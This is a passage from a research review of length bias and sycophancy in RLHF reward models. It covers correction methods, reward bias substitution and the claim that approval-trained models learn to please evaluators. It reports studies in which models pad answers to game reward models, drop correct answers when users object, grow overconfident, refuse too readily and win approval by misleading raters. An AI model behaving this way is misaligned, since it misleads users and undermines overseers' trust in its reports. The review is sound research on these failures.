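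Each cell gives the new reward model's accuracy and the correlation between length and score.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Selected by confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

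Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and left a reward model barely more accurate than chance. It deleted only a little over a tenth of the pairs, so lost data probably doesn't explain the low accuracy. More likely, the original model had learned little besides length.

On Stack, balancing produced the best result of the study. The reward model's accuracy remained well above chance, and the policy trained on it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203. Those answers beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time, even though the judges may have favoured longer answers. Ordinary PPO's answers on Stack usually ran into the 256-token limit, and an answer that stops mid-sentence is easy to beat. But being cut off was not enough to make an answer lose, since the policy trained with random pairs also wrote answers of about 256 tokens and won 58% of the time.

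For RLCD, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62 after balancing, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues took this as a sign that length bias can be hard to eliminate. Another possibility is that the reward model had learned to give higher scores to something that usually takes more words, such as elaboration. Balancing stops length from predicting the label, but other features can still correlate with length.

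On RLCD, the random pairs seemed to improve the reward model but did not shorten the policy's answers. The reward model's accuracy stayed at 80% and its correlation with length fell from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy trained on it wrote longer answers than ordinary PPO (112 tokens against 94) and won only 44% of the time.

### Separating length from quality

Balancing throws data away. Other researchers kept the data and tried to split the score into a part that reflects length and a part that reflects quality.

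Shen and colleagues used a *product of experts*, a method that trains two models together and multiplies their outputs:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y) \times r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$$

Multiplying the two experts' outputs is the same as adding their logarithms, so the sum is what has to fit each choice. Suppose the best-fitting gap for length is 0.23, as in the WebGPT data. If the bias expert already accounts for all of it, rewarding length in the main expert as well doesn't improve the fit. PPO then uses the main expert alone.

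The labels determine only the combined score, so the main expert could just as well supply all of the 0.23 and the bias expert none of it. Shen and colleagues therefore limited the bias expert in ways that should steer it toward simple patterns. They gave it 560 million parameters, compared with the main expert's seven billion, and a higher learning rate. They also added random noise to its input, which obscured the words but not how many there were.

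The division only partly worked. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for the reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. In tests with BLOOMZ, the bias expert predicted people's choices about as well as the main expert, at roughly 67% each, so it had probably learned much besides length.

The effect on the policy was larger. Ordinary PPO made Alpaca's answers to the HH-RLHF prompts 34% longer, while PPO with the main expert made them 14% longer. Human raters preferred the answers from PPO with the main expert, which scored 57.5% against ordinary PPO's and 54.2% against the SFT model's, counting a tie as half a win. The lower score against the SFT model suggests that ordinary PPO may not have improved on it at all. But the raters saw a limited number of samples, and Shen and colleagues said their method reduced length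 bias without necessarily eliminating it.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly separates length from quality, using a reward model with two output layers, called heads, on top of a shared network. One head's scores are trained to follow length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it, while their sum is trained to predict people's choices. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head. Unlike methods that rely on a small model to pick up the right shortcut, this one builds the separation into training. But if good answers to some prompts are usually longer, forcing the quality head to ignore everything correlated with length removes some of the credit those answers deserve.

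Bu and colleagues (2025) looked at how length correction affected reward models on prompts for which people favoured the longer answer. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the results, length balancing and a two-headed design each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on those prompts. Both also lowered its overall accuracy, even though they reduced the correlation with length as intended.

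A third approach leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assumed that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\text{len}(y))$$

The calibration method estimated the length bonus by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many answers, which gave the average score at each length. It then subtracted that average from each answer's score. Suppose, for example, that answers of about 1,000 characters average 2.0 points and answers of about 2,000 characters average 2.6. A 2,000-character answer that scores 3.0 is 0.4 above the average for its length, while a 1,000-character answer that scores 2.7 is 0.7 above. The shorter answer therefore ranks higher after calibration, despite its lower raw score.

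The method needs no new labels or training, and calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. On RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, it raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. The largest gain was 9.22 points and the largest loss was 1.02. Simply subtracting 0.001 from the score for each character raised accuracy by an average of 2.18 points, only about one point less than the fitted curve.

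Like other statistical corrections for length, the method assumes that short and long answers are equally good on average, so it can score short answers too highly when they leave out key facts. The gains on RewardBench suggest that length bias was a bigger problem than this for most of these models, at least on that benchmark.

### Reward models that penalize padding

By the time of these later studies, the developers of leading open reward models had begun curating their data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested four of the resulting models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a language model that predates ChatGPT.

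They used grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of length. For each problem, a language model generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. A model with no length bias would have the same accuracy in the first two columns. The last column shows accuracy on verbose answers after Fein and colleagues' proposed correction.

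| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it chose correctly 84% of the time when the right answer was much longer. The four newer models were biased against longer answers. They still chose the correct answer more often than not when it was verbose, but AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong answer in 44% of these pairs, compared with 19% when the correct answer was concise. It is reasonable to mark a padded correct answer below a concise one, but not below a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

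On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, the newer models' scores were nevertheless positively correlated with length (0.27 to 0.47). The two results are compatible if the better answers in that benchmark tend to be longer.

The correction works inside the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference, scaled to length one, as the direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents verbosity. They call this a *linear probe*. They then removed the part of each representation that lies along it:

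$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

This can correct both kinds of bias. If the score is a weighted sum $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, the correction changes it by $-(\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{p})$. When $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{p}$ is positive, the model has been rewarding verbosity and the correction removes that bonus; when it is negative, the correction removes a penalty.

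The correction significantly improved three of the four newer models on verbose answers. The fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, made a small gain that could be chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction left DeBERTa slightly below 50% on both kinds of answer. Much as with the balanced WebGPT data, removing length showed that the reward model's scores had depended on almost nothing else relevant to the task.

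Lamparth and colleagues compared the probe with Huang's calibration by having each of the five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. As intended, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to a set of general instructions. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation went from positive to negative for three of the newer models.

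This can happen because the calibration curve pools all prompts. If hard prompts get long answers and low scores, the pooled curve may be nearly flat even though the longer of two answers to any one prompt usually scores higher. A policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and the pooled curve can misrepresent how length affects scores in those comparisons.

The probe cut the within-prompt correlation to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the answers selected with the probe were correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% without any correction and 61.2% with calibration. These differences are small, and because the two studies share authors, the probe's own developers were comparing it with a rival method. The probe also failed with AllenAI-Llama-8B on the general instructions, where the answers selected after the correction won only 46% of the time against those selected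 before.

### When another feature takes the place of length

Picking from 64 ready-made answers is a mild test, because a policy in training can change its answers in ways that none of the 64 show. Lamparth and colleagues therefore trained a policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B. They used GRPO and subtracted a simple length penalty:

$$R'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

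With $\lambda$ at 8, every extra 100 tokens cost eight points. The results below are averages over four training runs for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (written answers) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
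| Correct answers abandoned after the user objected | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy less accurate and slightly more confident on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The policy's stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems and called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their levels before training, so the penalty caused the changes, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

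The sycophancy measure in the last row did not change significantly. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user objected, which left less room for an increase.

Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern *reward bias substitution*. A reward model usually overvalues several features at once, and when a developer removes the reward for one, training may push the policy further toward another. They suspect that the other feature here is confidence. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty encourages the policy to drop phrases like "I'm not entirely sure", which reward models already score lower. When Fein and colleagues added that kind of hedge to correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 points.

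The reward model's preference for confident wording is a plausible but incomplete explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four fifths of that growth came from falling accuracy, which a preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether this preference was driving the change. They also tested only one policy and one reward model, and the size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for accuracy at the higher penalty. They cite a similar result from Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a length penalty to three larger models and still saw quality decline late in training, apparently because the policies had come to refuse requests too readily.

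Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and the covariance formula, applied to features other than length, helps explain why this can miss the problem. If a correction takes away one point of reward for each standard deviation of length, the ideal policy's average for another feature $f$ changes by about

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, L)}{\beta}$$

where $L$ is length in standard deviations and the covariance is across the *starting model's own answers*. Set $\beta$ to 1 and measure every feature in standard deviations. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5, the correction lowers average accuracy by half a standard deviation. If they tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5, the same correction raises accuracy by the same amount. And if they tend to contain more hedging, it makes the policy sound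 more confident.

A fixed test set has its own correlations with length, which may be quite different from those in a policy's outputs. The corrected reward model would get the same score on the test set whichever policy it was used with, although the correction helps one policy and harms another.

Lamparth and colleagues proved this by constructing four starting models on which the same correction has different effects. It succeeds on the first, succeeds but shifts another irrelevant feature on the second, shifts such a feature and lowers quality on the third, and only lowers quality on the fourth. No score computed on the fixed set of answers can distinguish the four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The proof requires these answers to be unlike the starting model's. If they come from that model and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can reweight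 them to estimate what training will do.

The more direct remedy is to train a policy on the corrected reward and measure both the quality of its answers and features that the correction did not target, such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind and found none that reported all of these measurements. Twelve showed that the trained policy's answers improved, but not whether another bias had grown.

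## How length bias compares with sycophancy

Correcting for length may also change sycophancy, depending on how closely the two biases are related. Both may arise because raters slightly prefer some feature, the reward model scores it higher, and optimization makes it common. The evidence for this shared cause is fairly good. The biases may also occur together, so that a reward model with one tends to have the other and correcting one reduces both, but most tests of this have come out negative.

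### Agreement in the preference labels

Sharma and colleagues first measured sycophancy in five AI assistants from 2023. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4, the most robust of the five, did so on 42%. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or argument if the user claimed to like it, and when a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error in their analysis.

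To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which Shen's group had measured length bias. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the human choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

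Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither has more. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters to raters, all else being equal. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score replaced by a weighted sum of named features. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

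No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

The lean toward agreement in the labels was apparently no larger than the lean toward length. A six-point preference for agreement means an answer wins 56% of the time instead of 50%, which corresponds to a best-fitting reward advantage of 0.24. The longer answer in the WebGPT data had an advantage of 0.23. The comparison is loose, since the datasets differ and only the regression holds other features fixed.

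The regression can't show how length bias and sycophancy relate, because it has no measure of length. The paper's appendix lists 24 questions that GPT-4 answered about each pair (the results combine two of them, on stated and implied beliefs), and none is about which answer is longer. The closest are about which answer is more concise, meaning that it uses fewer unnecessary words, which is more informative, and which is more thorough and exhaustive. These questions separate padding from detail, which a word count mixes together. But if answers that agree with the user also tend to differ in length, the weight on agreement could include some of the effect of length. As a check, the researchers left out features one at a time and found consistent trends, but this is only indirect evidence about length, which nobody labelled.

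### Agreement that the user deserved

Raters who prefer agreeable answers aren't necessarily rewarding sycophancy, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement, as well as grade each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly validating it. The answers came from the preference datasets HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The last contains choices among four answers by people in five countries.

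| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the more agreeable answer. That rule is the counterpart of the length heuristic, which was right 56% to 63% of the time on the datasets Singhal's group studied. Neither accuracy can be read as an error rate.

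Much of the raters' preference for agreement was appropriate. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favored agreement with invalid claims about morality or relationships, by 23.4 points. On those claims, the margin in HH-RLHF was 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly penalized agreement, by 2.3 points.

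Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. They did not rule out a subtler one. If most users in a dataset are right, raters can have good reasons to favour agreement, and a reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general. Length bias develops in the same way, since longer answers are often better and the reward model learns to reward length.

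### The same condition for both

The covariance formula that predicts how much RLHF lengthens answers also applies to agreement with a user's false belief, the case for which Shapira and colleagues derived it. Under weak optimization, the ideal policy agrees with the false belief more often than the SFT model does if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SFT}}[r \mid \text{agrees}] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{SFT}}[r \mid \text{corrects}]$$

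The SFT model's agreeing answers must score higher on average than its correcting ones. This is the same condition as for length, which must have a positive covariance with the score. A yes-or-no feature such as agreement has a positive covariance with the score exactly when answers that have it score higher on average than answers that don't.

Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores. A few very high-scoring answers that agree with the user can then make agreement more common, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

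The researchers also worked out what the labels must be like for the reward to favour agreement. Only pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects can create the gap. For those pairs, they defined a measure of rater bias:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

If a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, it gives agreement a higher average score whenever $B(x)$ is positive. The gap of 0.23 between longer and shorter WebGPT answers is a cruder version of the same quantity.

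$B(x)$ can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose there are ten such pairs. In nine of them, the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time, and each pair contributes 0.41. In the tenth, the agreeing answer endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time, contributing −4.60. The average is about −0.1, so the reward model scores the correcting answer higher on average, although the agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons.

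Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from an ordinary chat model. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others.

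That split between prompts may explain why optimization has affected sycophancy less consistently than length. Singhal's helpfulness reward models mostly scored longer answers higher, and PPO lengthened answers on all three tasks. A reward that favours agreement on a minority of prompts can raise or lower the overall rate of sycophancy, depending on which prompts a developer uses and how large the score gaps are.

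### Optimizing against Claude 2's preference model

Results from Anthropic's own models were similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. The preference model was trained partly on the HH-RLHF data they analysed. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

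During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem and to tailor its feedback to what the user liked. Reinforcement learning also made an older Anthropic model more likely to tailor its feedback and to adopt users' wrong suggestions, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated mistakes about poems. Claude 2 already showed both kinds of sycophancy when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

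The preference model still passed over answers that were more truthful than the ones it selected. The researchers made a second version by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. This version consistently selected less sycophantic answers from the same candidates. Optimizing against the ordinary preference model could therefore reduce sycophancy but leave more of it than necessary.

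Another experiment shows how a preference for detail can look like a preference for agreement. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a short correction without details 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, and even on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher only 45% of the time.

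So the preference for endorsement depended heavily on the response it was compared with. The endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model, while people had written the short corrections. The 95% figure may therefore reflect elaboration and polish as much as agreement. The experiment did not vary length separately, but it suggests that a reward model that overvalues detail can prefer a false answer because the true one is brief. In such cases, length bias would produce sycophancy even if the reward model did not reward agreement.

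### What the user believes

The most obvious difference between the two biases is that a model needs information about the user's view to be sycophantic, but not to pad an answer. The padded answer about the magnet is repetitive no matter who asked, but "You're right, it's the paper and plastic cups" is sycophantic only if the user suggested the cups.

A reward model can measure length from the answer alone, but it has to compare the answer with the prompt to measure agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy can favour either side of a debate. Raters may prefer answers that endorse the user's view, whichever side the user takes, so a dataset that gives equal space to opposing views can still teach a reward model to prefer agreement.

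The corrections differ accordingly. A length penalty needs only a token count. The correction for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \, A(x,y) \, F(x)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the user's belief and $F$ is 1 if that belief is false. The penalty $\lambda$ is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. If every agreeing answer scores exactly one point above every correcting one, $\lambda$ is one point. The arithmetic is as simple as for length, but a developer has to know which beliefs are false and detect endorsement reliably, including endorsement that is only implied. The researchers expect any practical detector to make errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

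Experiments on personalization also suggest that sycophancy responds to information about a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a claim, sometimes preceded by a profile of its supposed author. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, while a long analytical text with no person in it slightly lowered the rate. But an earlier conversation with a *different* user also raised the rate, so the models did not need accurate information about the user to become more agreeable.

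The rater's own beliefs may also matter, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer an answer that endorses it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. The same reasoning doesn't apply to length, because a liking for long answers doesn't depend on who wrote the question. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own prompts, and the 23-point margin there for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But Chatbot Arena differs from the other datasets in many ways, and none of these studies tested the conjecture directly.

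Length bias can also arise without any rater to please, which is another reason not to treat it and sycophancy as the same bias. In RLCD, the labels favoured longer answers even though no human chose between them.

But this doesn't separate length bias from sycophancy, because sycophancy also has sources other than raters' approval. One is the deference that Yao's group found in models trained only to predict text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another possible source in the instructions given to AI judges. They trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose rubric emphasized a value such as empathy or social harmony. The model's inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than when the rubric played down the same value. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised agreement in some cases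 and lowered it in others.

### Reward models with opposite length biases

Fein and colleagues measured length bias and sycophancy in the same five reward models, so their results can be used to check whether the two are linked. If they were, a reward model that no longer favoured long answers should also be less likely to favour answers that agree with mistaken users.

For the agreement test, they used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and recorded how often the reward model scored that answer highest. The second column below comes from their mathematics problems. It shows how much a reward model's accuracy changed when the correct answer was verbose instead of concise, so a positive number means verbosity raised accuracy.

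| Reward model | Effect of verbosity on accuracy | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +34 points | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25 points | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −12 points | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −8 points | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −14 points | 24% | 96% |

DeBERTa rewarded verbosity most and AllenAI-Llama-8B penalized it most, yet these two sided with wrong users more often than the other three. None of the four newer models showed the old preference for verbose answers, but their rates of siding with a wrong user ranged from 24% to 58%. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation, and three of them share a training pipeline. Among these five, though, the direction of a model's length bias did little to predict how often it sided with a wrong user.

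The linear probe had reduced the penalty for verbose answers by removing a single direction inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues tried the same method on agreement, using the difference between answers that repeat the user's suggestion and answers that don't. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, the rate at which it accepted a user's correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On multiple-choice mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse in both respects. The rate at which it sided with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

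The researchers concluded that agreement overlaps with useful signals inside the reward models. This is plausible because a user's suggestion is evidence about the answer. Length can be informative too, but the verbosity direction came from pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in wordiness. No such pair exists for factual agreement, because a developer can't make a correct answer endorse a false claim without changing what it asserts.

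The failed correction is therefore good evidence that sycophancy is harder to remove than length bias, but weaker evidence about where each bias came from. The same flaw in the preference data could produce one bias that a single direction captures and another that no single direction does.

### Five biases in one test

Praising the question or echoing the user's phrasing can make an answer more sycophantic without changing its factual content. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested roughly this kind of sycophancy as one of five features, using questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote each answer to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, then rewrote the result to remove those qualities. People and reward models chose between the two versions.

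On average, people mildly disliked the five exaggerated features, while a strong reward model favoured them. On this test, the reward models clearly overvalued length but not agreement. Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often.

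However, the reward models were not good at judging agreement. They picked the agreeable answer about as often as people did, but often on different questions, and their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs.

When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who used one of them to check for sycophancy could introduce a bias that the reward models did not have.

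The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples meant to remove each bias, 1,000 for length and 500 for sycophancy. To make each example, they took the losing answer from an ordinary preference pair, made it longer or more sycophantic, and kept it labeled as the losing answer. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models preferred the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
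|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining reduced the reward models' preference for long answers. The other three changes could be due to chance. For sycophancy, the models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attributed this to correcting a preference that was already weaker than people's. If they are right, penalizing agreeable answers made the reward models reject some that people liked for good reasons. Developers' efforts to remove the preference for verbosity had overshot in much the same way.

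### Shorter answers that endorse the user

Sycophantic answers can be shorter than other answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, other Reddit users had decided that the poster was at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that an AI judge classified as endorsing the poster were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than answers that did not, with a 95% interval of 108.9 to 140.0 characters. A likely reason is that telling people they behaved badly takes more explanation and tact than telling them they did nothing wrong.

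In this setting the two biases work against each other. By the covariance formula, if a starting model has the same pattern, a reward model that overvalues length will make it less likely to endorse the poster, and a length penalty will make it more likely to. A developer who penalizes padding could therefore make a model more sycophantic without changing how the reward model treats agreement.

The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. When Lamparth and colleagues asked the same models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable link between the verdict and length. In their reinforcement learning experiment, a length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned correct answers. But giving up a correct answer to a trivia question is different from excusing someone's behaviour, and the correlation on the Reddit posts may not hold for other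 topics.

### Which definition covers both

If sycophancy is defined broadly as seeking approval in unwanted ways, it includes both padding and agreement when they win undeserved credit. Both can enter through the same labels, which can favor them by about the same amount, and the same formula describes how training amplifies them. But the definition also covers jargon, bold text and a confident tone whenever raters or reward models give them too much credit. Because it groups features by how they come to be rewarded, it gives no reason to expect a model with one of them to have the others.

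Raters' approval does not fully explain either bias. The preference for length in RLCD and the deference of models trained only to predict text did not come from anyone's approval, although later training on approval could strengthen both.

Sycophancy, defined narrowly as agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, is separate from length bias, because an answer of any length can correct the user or endorse a falsehood. Evidence from reward models also supports treating them separately in practice. Models with opposite length biases were about equally likely to favour answers that agreed with mistaken users, and a correction that worked for length bias failed for agreement. To find out whether a model is sycophantic, a developer therefore has to test how it responds to users' beliefs, even if its length bias is already known.

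## What the length findings added to the argument about pleasing raters

A model's length bias is a poor guide to whether that model is sycophantic. But the length studies also bear on the more general argument that training on approval produces models that please their evaluators, which has five premises:

1. People who rate answers err in systematic ways.
2. The reward model learns their errors.
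3. Optimization makes the overrated features more common in the policy's answers.
4. The evaluator has the same biases and therefore reports progress.
5. More capable models find errors that are harder to see.

Without the last premise, the argument is about a fault that developers can find and fix, but if the premise is true, the fault gets harder to find as models improve.

Casper, Davies and colleagues made versions of all these points in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in July 2023, three months before the Llama-7B study of length. They called a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would take a method other than RLHF. They classed raters' careless mistakes as tractable and models' ability to win approval by misleading raters as fundamental. Their examples of misleading raters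 were confident errors and sycophancy, and did not include length.

### How far length supports each premise

The argument about pleasing raters depends on systematic errors, because random errors tend to cancel. If raters independently choose the worse answer 20% of the time, a majority vote of five raters chooses it only about 6% of the time. If they are all wrong on the same pairs, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, however many raters vote. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to working conditions. If stress shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction, collecting more labels won't remove the shift, and checking whether raters agree won't reveal it. They present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it.

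Comparing answers in pairs can distort the results further. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always recognize that one option is worth 1. They recognize that another is worth 10 only 40% of the time, and otherwise think it is worthless. The first option wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second is worth more on average. Length is like the first option because raters almost always notice it, whereas accuracy is often easy to miss.

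Still, the length findings are only weak evidence that raters err. Raters in several datasets preferred longer answers, but only slightly, and the preference was partly justified because longer answers often contained more. Hosking's finding that crowdworkers overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive answers is better evidence.

The evidence that reward models overvalue length is much stronger, but it doesn't quite fit the premise that they learn this from raters. WebGPT's raters only slightly favoured longer answers, while the reward model trained on their choices favoured them strongly. In the tests by Bharadwaj's group, reward models usually preferred artificially lengthened answers and people usually didn't. So reward models add errors of their own, and a policy that exploits those errors may score well with the reward model while annoying the raters. Casper and colleagues listed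 such errors as a separate problem, which they thought could arise even when the labels were correct.

The length findings support the premise about amplification best. A gap of a few tokens between preferred and rejected answers was enough for training to double the length of a policy's answers, roughly as the covariance formula predicts. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for a developer who skips reinforcement learning and simply picks the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. The average of any feature $g$ then changes by

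$$N \, \mathrm{Cov}\left(g, \, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. If the score depended only on length, the best of 16 answers would on average be longer than 94% of the starting model's answers.

Repeated rounds of training can make the problem worse. Casper and colleagues warned that when developers collect new comparisons from a trained policy, features with overestimated rewards become more common in the data and those with underestimated rewards disappear. If the policy has stopped writing short answers, raters can't show that they would have preferred one.

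Whether evaluators share the bias depends on who they are. Many AI judges in 2023 favoured longer answers, and AlpacaEval's original win rates rose when a model was just told to give more detail. The evidence about people is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters also tended to favour longer answers, but human raters in Shen and colleagues' experiment preferred the policy trained on a less length-biased reward.

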